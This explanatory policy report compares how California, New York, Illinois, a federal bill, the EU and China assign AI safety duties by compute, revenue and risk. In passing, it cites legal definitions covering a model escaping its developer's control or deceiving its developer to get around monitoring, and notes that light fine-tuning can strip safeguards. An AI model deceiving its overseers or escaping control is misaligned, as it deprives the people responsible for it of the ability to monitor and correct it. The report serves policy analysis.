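# Different Safety Obligations for Frontier and Smaller AI Developers

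## What does it mean to give AI developers different safety duties?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI that put the heaviest safety duties, such as publishing a plan for handling severe risks, on a small group of companies and give other developers light duties or none. Banking, workplace-safety and environmental rules also set different duties for different classes of firm, a practice called tiering. In AI, tiering is only about three years old. People still disagree about whether the top group should be the companies with the most capable models, the companies with the most money, or the companies whose models add most to the danger.

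Google, whose parent company brings in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, trains the Gemini models. Arcee AI is an American start-up of about 30 people, according to Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI released a 400B parameter open source Llama 4 Maverick challenger*. In April 2026 Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking, which it built to compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus at tasks where a model works through many steps on its own. Training the base model took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost roughly $20 million, which The Decoder put at about half of all the venture capital Arcee had raised. If someone used a model like this to help build a weapon, the developer's small size would not reduce the harm to the victims. But a duty that Google would hardly notice could prevent Arcee from building its next model. What safety duties should each company have?

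### Some terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter in use (parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts) and each token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Trinity has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them at a time, and Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens. So its training compute comes to about

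6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

plus whatever Arcee spent afterwards on turning the base model into one that reasons at length.

In US laws and bills, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to. Training Trinity's base model took about one seventy-fifth of that amount, so this model probably does not make Arcee a frontier developer, however well it performs.

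Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops that two Washington think tanks ran in 2023, distinguished two meanings of "frontier model." It can mean a model at or beyond the current cutting edge, which moves as the field advances. It can also mean any model above a certain level of danger, a category that comes to include models far behind the best. A fixed training-compute threshold like 10^26 operations tends to fit the first meaning initially, but fits it less well as more developers can afford to train models above the threshold.

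An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, which gives it similar abilities for less compute. Any rule that counts training operations can therefore miss capable distilled models. The first version of New York's law tried to address this by setting a threshold of $5 million in compute costs for models distilled from frontier models, compared with $100 million for others, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

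Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A million small frauds would not normally count, since no single incident would be large enough.

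A safety framework, finally, is a developer's written procedures for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models.

### The usual duties and what they cost

Most proposals draw on the same short list of duties. The burden on a small firm depends on how much the cost of each duty falls with the firm's size, and most of these costs do not fall much.

- Publishing a safety framework and keeping to it. SB 53 has the largest developers cover ten topics, among them the capability levels that would signal a catastrophic risk, the safeguards they would then apply, and how they decide whether to release a model. Specialists need about as long to write this for a firm with a hundred customers as for one with a hundred million.
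- Testing models for dangerous capabilities. The cost depends on how many models the developer makes and how deep the tests go. Revenue hardly enters into it.
- Reporting serious incidents. This is the exception. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, noted that reporting costs a developer something only when an incident happens. Still, a developer has to watch for incidents before it can report them, and the watching costs money every month.
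- Securing the weights against theft. A thief who wants a model brings the same tools whoever owns it, so a decent defence has a high minimum price. (Once a developer has posted its weights online, the duty has little left to protect.)
- Paying for an outside audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. A bigger company gives the auditor more to look at, but even a small audit needs people who understand the safety of advanced models, and they are scarce.

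Suppose the whole list had a fixed cost of $2 million a year. This figure is invented, and the real one could be several times higher or lower. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the point at which California's heavier duties begin, would spend 0.4% of a year's revenue on these duties. A start-up that had raised $40 million in total, roughly Arcee's position, would spend 5% of that money, and would owe the same amount again the next year.

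The true gap may be wider. Bommasani and colleagues observed that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so disclosing it is cheap, but this is most true of established developers. California's legislature found that the major developers were already voluntarily writing and publishing frameworks before SB 53 required them to, so the law raised their costs less than it would for a firm starting from nothing.

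### Capability, resources or risk

The most direct way to divide safety duties is by what each developer's models can do. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a pathogen, developers whose models could do so should have the greatest obligations. A regulator can look for this capability in test results, or use training compute as a stand-in.

Dividing developers by resources means basing their duties on what they can afford, measured by revenue, staff or spending on AI. The argument rests on the fixed costs described above and the fear that only the largest developers would survive heavy rules. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

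Risk contribution is the broadest of the bases. It is how much a developer's conduct adds to the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on the model's capability, who can use it, whether its safeguards hold, and what people could already do without it. One part of SB 53 reflects this idea. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can get in much the same form from sources other than AI models.

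These bases often pick out the same companies, since the most capable models have mostly come from firms that could spend heavily. They need not. Imagine three developers:

- A bank with $50 billion in revenue trains a mediocre general-purpose model to sort its own documents.
- A research lab with almost no revenue has the most capable model in the world, and lets a few dozen vetted customers use it behind strong safeguards.
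- A start-up trains a model a few months behind the lab's and posts the weights online, where people soon pass around copies without the safeguards.

The heaviest duties would fall on the lab if they were based on capability, and on the bank if they were based on resources. If they were based on contribution to risk, they would fairly plausibly fall on the start-up, although that depends on how much the lab's few months' lead in capability matters and how well its vetting works.

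Bommasani and colleagues warned that rules based on company size could catch large firms in other industries that are merely exploring AI, and could miss small makers of influential and potentially risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. They added that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could also look small by a measure such as head count. They advised matching the measure to the rule's purpose, using revenue or staff to protect start-ups, test results to prevent misuse, and number of users to catch large-scale disruption.

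If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, risk contribution seems the right basis for assigning duties, but nobody can measure it in advance. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts. It can get test results only once there is a model to test, and it learns how people use the model only after release, which is too late for a duty to train the model carefully. Legislators therefore rely on things they can measure early. Training compute is an awkward case because it tracks both capability and spending, so a compute threshold spares poorer developers even though it isn't defined in terms of money. Toner and Fist saw this as an advantage, but it also means that the threshold can look like a judgement about danger when it partly measures wealth.

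### Thresholds, tiers, exemptions, delays and subsidies

Once legislators have picked a basis they still have to turn it into rules, and the tools for this are easy to confuse.

A threshold is a rule that applies more duties to developers when a measured quantity exceeds a set value, such as 10^26 operations of compute. A tier is a class of developers, defined by one or more thresholds, with its own list of duties. SB 53 has two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents. Large frontier developers, which also exceed the law's revenue threshold, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments.

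An exemption releases some firms from a duty. US workplace-safety rules, for instance, excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. A delay makes the duty start later. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that grew large well after the law took effect would have 90 days to publish its framework. An earlier draft of SB 53 delayed outside audits until 2030, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow.

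With a subsidy, the firm keeps the duty but someone else pays part of the cost. The 2023 US executive order on AI did something similar when it directed officials to help make test environments available to developers.

Exemptions, delays and subsidies have different effects on safety. Suppose a start-up's model is dangerous. Under an exemption, no law requires anyone to check it. Under a delay, no law requires a check until the date arrives, and if the model's weights are open, that may be too late to help. A subsidy gets the model checked at public expense. Thresholds also create a problem because firms can aim to stay just below them. Toner and Fist compared this to the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to break large payments into smaller ones.

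### Fairness and taking part

The discussion so far has been about which developers should have which duties. A separate question is whether developers take part less if they think the division is unfair.

How a developer can cooperate less depends on the scheme. It can decline to sign a voluntary commitment. Under a statute, it can keep a model out of the jurisdiction, lobby for repeal, plan its training to stay below the threshold, or do the least that the wording allows. Two ideas from behavioural economics suggest why unfairness might lead a developer to do these things. Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up some gain to avoid an unequal outcome. Conditional cooperation means contributing to a common good only as much as others do, or seem likely to. For example, a large developer would be a conditional cooperator if it stopped sharing safety findings because its exempt rivals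 shared none.

A developer that avoids heavier safety duties might also just be saving money. Toner and Fist worried that heavy duties would drive developers to find ways around them, which could happen even if no developer thought the duties were unfair. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, but they call for different remedies. Making the duties cheaper should bring developers back if they left because of the cost, even when their rivals have no duties, but it may do little if they object to the inequality and the gap remains.

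It is also unclear whether large or small developers have the stronger complaint. A large company can object that a start-up with an equally dangerous model has no safety duties. The start-up can answer that identical duties would take a far larger share of its resources. Governments have had a similar argument for over thirty years under the climate treaties, whose principle of common but differentiated responsibilities requires all states to act, but not to the same extent.

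### From the 2023 order to the laws of 2026

In the United States, policymakers first assigned safety duties according to the model, and later also considered the company developing it. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until officials could set better thresholds (Federal Register, 2023). The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes systemic risk above a lower threshold of 10^25. The same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined the 10^26 threshold with a model cost of at least $100 million, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. The governor vetoed it, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), among other things, that smaller models might be just as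 dangerous. SB 53, which became law a year after the veto, on 29 September 2025, kept the compute threshold but replaced the model's cost with the developer's revenue. New York first defined large developers by their spending on compute, then switched to California's revenue test in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would count spending on AI as well as revenue. It went to committee, and in mid-September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill to clear committee over the summer had yet reached the House floor.

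## What do current laws and bills ask of large and smaller developers?

The American laws classify developers first by the computing power they have used and then by revenue. Under California's SB 53, a company that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no obligations. A company that has trained one has limited obligations, which increase greatly once its annual revenue passes $500 million. The EU classifies developers only by their models. The developer of any model deemed to pose systemic risk has the full set of obligations, whatever the company's size, though a small developer may write shorter reports.

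In the table, a larger class of developer also owes everything listed for the smaller classes under the same law.

| Law or bill | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | All frontier developers | Short report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protection for whistleblowers |
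| | Large: over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large: over $500 million yearly revenue | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours; registration with the state |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
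| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | All frontier developers | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours; obedience to emergency orders |
| | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Safety framework; yearly audit; federal registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| | Very large: over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |
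| EU AI Act | All providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation; copyright policy; summary of training data |
| | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Model evaluations; reduction of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; security |

### California

California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that they wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law spares smaller companies mainly through its compute threshold, which counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). But under the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used that much computing power, or intends to. So a start-up that downloads someone else's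 frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power does not seem to become a frontier developer, even if the fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report has seven items, none of which concerns danger: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. About a page would probably be enough, and the law accepts a model card (a descriptive sheet that many developers already publish) if it contains the same information.

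The duty to report incidents also applies to all frontier developers. They have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or its loss of control of a model, only if this has led to death or bodily injury. It must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

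Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. They may not punish or silence employees responsible for addressing safety incidents who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. Unlike the rest of the law, the whistleblower rules cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including ones trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

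A large frontier developer must also write a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a reason. It must follow the framework, so a promise that was voluntary in 2024 is now enforceable. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. This matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling access to it. The developer must also give safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and send monthly updates to the person who raised one.

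The two classes differ even more in enforcement. SB 53 provides civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the section that creates them covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the chapter contains no fine for it, as it does for a large developer. Most of the smaller developers' duties therefore seem to have little enforcement behind them, although the state's attorney general might try to use California's general law against unlawful business practices, and employees can sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them.

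California's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training which class it will be in, how simple the test for each class is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

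The review is not well designed to catch the problem described in the finding. The department's task is to keep the first two definitions aimed at models and developers "at the frontier" and the third aimed at companies that are "well-resourced", which would tend to raise the thresholds as the best models grow. The task does not include looking for dangerous models that are cheap or a year behind the frontier. The department could still raise the matter, because it must assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, but it can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to make them.

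### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally measured size differently, by computing costs. Its $100 million threshold for developers applied to their total spending on computing power to train frontier models, while its $5 million threshold for distillation applied to the computing cost of a single distilled model.

The distillation clause alone would not have made a small company subject to the act. A start-up that spent $6 million on distilling a rival's model would have had a frontier model, but would still have been $94 million short of the total spending at which the act applied. The clause would mainly have affected developers already over that total, by requiring them to include their cheaper distilled models in their safety plans.

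A March 2026 amendment to New York's law replaced the compute-cost test and the distillation clause with California's revenue test. This changes which developers are in the top class. A lab with rich investors and few customers could easily have spent $100 million on training, but it might need years to reach $500 million in sales, if it ever does. The change makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but New York is no longer trying out an alternative way to define the top class.

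Some differences remain between the New York and California laws. New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will require them to register with the state. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois kept the same broad structure and added a duty that California had considered and dropped. Under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require this. The rest of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, so large developers will have a year to work under their frameworks before the audits begin. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from the audit, which saves them money but means that no one outside the firm is legally required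 to check its work.

The three states' laws have ended up similar, possibly because they require large developers to do things these companies mostly did already. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign approaches through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed to gain support, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law.

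### The federal bill

In June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its first title dealt with frontier AI. Other parts covered subjects such as workforce development and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft used California's threshold, placing its binding duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that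 the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with new size thresholds. To count as large, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A third class, the very large frontier developer, starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

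The federal bill's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's figure. So at the first step, the spending test will usually decide whether a developer counts as large. A lab that earns $30 million a year and spends $800 million a year on AI would be large under the federal bill but not under California law. However, a developer has to pass both federal tests, so one that had spent $10 billion and sold almost nothing would have only the basic duties.

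The spending total includes money for security and for evaluating models as well as for training them, so a developer just below $1 billion could bring heavier duties on itself by testing its models more thoroughly. This gives such a developer a reason to test less, though probably a small one, since training costs much more than testing. The bill also appears to contain a drafting error. It counts the revenue and spending of affiliates towards the totals, but defines an affiliate only as a company linked through an intermediary. Read literally, that leaves out a lab whose parent owns it directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

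The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act called their framework "risk-based" in Rep. Jay Obernolte's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's duties do concern risk, but it classifies developers above 10^26 operations entirely by money.

#### What each class would owe

The bill would require somewhat more of the basic class than California does. Every frontier developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The bill also drops the condition that someone be injured, so a developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if no one had been hurt. This matters for a small company with a powerful model, because theft may be the first sign of trouble, and the copies will be impossible to recover by the time anyone is hurt.

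The transparency report would also be nominally longer than California's, because it includes any assessments of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework, and their results. But only large developers have to write a framework. A smaller frontier developer without one would apparently have no such assessments to report, so its report could be much like the Californian one.

The federal bill is less strict than California law in one respect. California forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the federal bill forbids only knowingly inaccurate statements in the transparency report. It would not cover a false reassurance in an interview.

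Any frontier developer, large or small, that breaks the transparency and reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A start-up that filed an incident report ten days late could in theory owe $10 million. A court might impose less, but a small frontier developer would have far more reason to take these duties seriously than it has under SB 53.

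Large developers would have to write and publish safety frameworks that meet minimum standards set by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would also have to register each year, disclose their main owners and pay a fee. Operating a frontier model without a current registration would cost $10,000 a day. Large developers would also have to report regularly on risks from internal use and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks.

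The bill would also require a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether a very large developer's framework and other precautions are good enough. The verifier would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. To meet the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether that is adequate. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

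A large developer could pass its audit by faithfully following a weak framework, so long as the framework met the federal minimum. Only a very large developer would need verification, in which an outsider judges whether its precautions are sufficient. That duty would start a year after the government first licenses a verifier able to do the work, so very large developers would have no extra duty if no suitable verifier came forward. Congress would get a yearly report on whether there are enough verifiers.

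The bill's strongest power would apply regardless of a developer's revenue. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Developers below the threshold of 10^26 operations would be exempt from these orders, however dangerous their models.

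Distillation, which New York removed from its law, is covered here in a limited form. An emergency order would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A separate company that had distilled the model independently would seem free to continue.

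#### Thresholds that can only rise

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary could increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years, but could not lower them. The bill's stated aim is for the thresholds to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not. The Under Secretary could therefore remove a developer who turns out to be harmless, but adding one who turns out to be dangerous would take an act of Congress.

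This restriction is odd because the official must consider, among other things, advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. The argument for the restriction is that companies making long-term investments would know that no official could bring them under the rules by lowering the threshold, and an agency could not slowly extend its reach to the whole industry. But while the official can raise a threshold that is too low, they cannot correct one that is too high.

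The bill would also make it harder for states to correct the mistake, because it would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors' guide to the bill, describes the clause as aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. But the clause would protect every company that builds or owns an AI model, including the many with no duties under the bill. If California's legislators concluded in 2028 that smaller companies' models had become dangerous, as they anticipated in their own finding, they could not require those companies to publish test results. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and apply laws that do not single out AI developers. The clause has no end date,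 whereas the June draft would have restricted states for three years.

A decent argument for federal rules of this kind is that a developer selling a model across the country would write one framework and report to one office. That helps small firms most, since they have the fewest lawyers. The argument is weaker for companies that the federal rules exempt, because the bill would remove their possible state duties without giving them federal ones.

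The bill's prospects were poor in December 2026. Its U.S. House of Representatives record showed no further action into September after its referral to two committees on 23 July. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and exit polls suggested that AI had weighed heavily with more than half of voters, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which added that it was still unclear what form new AI legislation would take. Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, so a new version may drop the parts that restrict officials and states.

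### The European Union

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four basic duties: to keep technical documentation, to give information to companies that build on the model, to adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and to publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are excused from the first two, unless the model poses systemic risk. By the estimate in the previous section, training the base version of Arcee's Trinity took about an eighth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes such risk. If Trinity's licence qualifies as free and open-source, Arcee would probably owe only the copyright policy and the summary in Europe.

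A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks, or earlier if it already knows that the model will pass that threshold. The developer can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it exceptionally does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Passing the EU threshold therefore creates only a presumption of systemic risk, whereas California classifies any model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, even if it has no dangerous capabilities.

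The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers whether the model's abilities or impact match those of models above the threshold, using evidence such as size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. One sign of impact is having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer's wealth is not a criterion. The Commission may also raise or lower the threshold. Of all the rules described here, these come closest to covering risky models wherever they appear, though they depend on officials noticing a dangerous model and acting before it has spread.

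The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. These duties apply regardless of the provider's revenue, and the fines make little allowance for size. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 million in sales could be fined up to three-quarters of a year's turnover. Elsewhere in the Act, the limit for small companies is the lower of two such figures, but that rule does not apply to these fines. The Commission must still keep the amount proportionate.

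Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which few small companies will ever exceed. Light fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing power, and whoever does it will not take on the original developer's duties. The Commission described the one-third threshold as indicative and said it could revise it.

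#### What the Code of Practice allows smaller companies

The Act is brief about how to meet its duties, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. Under the chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk before release, arrange outside evaluations, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

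The Code makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and either up to €50 million in turnover or up to €43 million in assets. It also makes them for small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets. Recital (h), in the chapter's preamble, states that these companies should have simpler ways to comply and may be exempt from some reporting.

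The Code's commitments make modest allowances for smaller signatories. A smaller signatory may give less detail in its model reports, to the extent that its size and capacity make this necessary. It may also ask the AI Office for support or resources when it has to find outside evaluators, which is an expensive part of complying. Any signatory may go without outside evaluators if it searched early and properly and found no qualified ones. Smaller companies still have to test for the same dangers as larger ones and reduce the risks to the same acceptable level.

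A lab with 200 staff, billions of euros from investors and hardly any sales could qualify as a small or medium-sized enterprise, because a low turnover is enough even if its assets are huge. It would not qualify if a large company owned a big enough share of it. Such a lab would meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test, provided it had some revenue. Misclassifying the lab would matter less in the EU, where it would only get to file shorter reports and receive some help.

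The Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 led to the amendments to the Act that EU legislators worked on in 2026. It aimed to extend to small mid-caps several concessions that the Act had reserved for small and medium-sized companies, such as simpler technical documentation. These concessions mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, for example in hiring or medicine. The proposal did not change the 10^25 presumption or the duties for systemic risk.

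### China

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, do not distinguish between developers by size, revenue or training compute. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and do not cover research or internal use. Any provider, whether a start-up or Alibaba, must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The assessment mainly covers unlawful or politically unacceptable content. A Chinese company that trained a very capable model and kept it in-house would have no obligations under these rules, while SB 53 would require a large developer in the same position to report on the risks of using it.

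## How well does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Training compute is a fairly good guide to capability when developers train their models in much the same way, but a much worse one when their methods differ. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. A 10^26 threshold meant to catch the most capable models therefore missed some of them.

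### Why legislators chose compute

The law-review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it in advance, an outsider can check it later, and it is related to danger. The link to danger comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its training compute rises. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. Versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. A compute threshold can therefore direct attention to models that might have abilities nobody has thought to test for.

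The usual rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token because a model does about two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 42 trillion tokens of training text needs

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (42 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

The developer chooses both numbers before training starts. Afterwards, an outsider can check the result against the hardware used. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable assumption for the Nvidia chips common in 2024, this run would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. A run of that size leaves invoices and electricity bills, and few small companies could pay for it.

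This model's exact figure is 1.008 × 10^26, barely over the American threshold. If the developer left out one trillion of the 42 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 9.8 × 10^25, and the model would be almost exactly as capable. California's law also counts later fine-tuning, so a developer that wanted to stay under the threshold would have to keep that small too, but it could plan for this.

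This kind of avoidance would matter little if the compute threshold still separated weak models from strong ones. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why it used to. For several years, most progress came from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Regulators could see who was buying the chips and energy and roughly predict how good the resulting models would be. Developers have since found several other ways to make models more capable.

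### How capable models stay below the line

Better algorithms are probably the most important factor. A developer that selects its data well, or uses a more efficient design, gets the same ability from fewer operations. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimated that such improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held over the 38 months from the US executive order of October 2023 to December 2026, the gain would be 2^(38/9), or about 19-fold. A model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would then need about 5 × 10^24 in December 2026, which is half the EU's threshold.

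The nine-month figure is rough, but Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the company's totals include training done after pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" models, so its strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, but it owes no transparency report on its models below the threshold. McCandlish said that because the rules relied on the threshold alone, they had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

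When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He can't be sure, since the other labs keep their figures secret.

Distillation also lowers the count, because a model learns more per operation from a stronger model's worked answers than from ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. A developer could then match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations using only 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold. They also estimated that growing a small trained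 model into a larger one saves 20% to 76% of training compute. These figures come from experiments designed for other purposes, so they could be far off.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed accounting for the compute saved when deciding whether a reused model passes the threshold. This should work when a company distils its own model. It would be harder to apply to a start-up that had quietly collected answers from a rival's model, because the regulator would first have to discover that it had done so.

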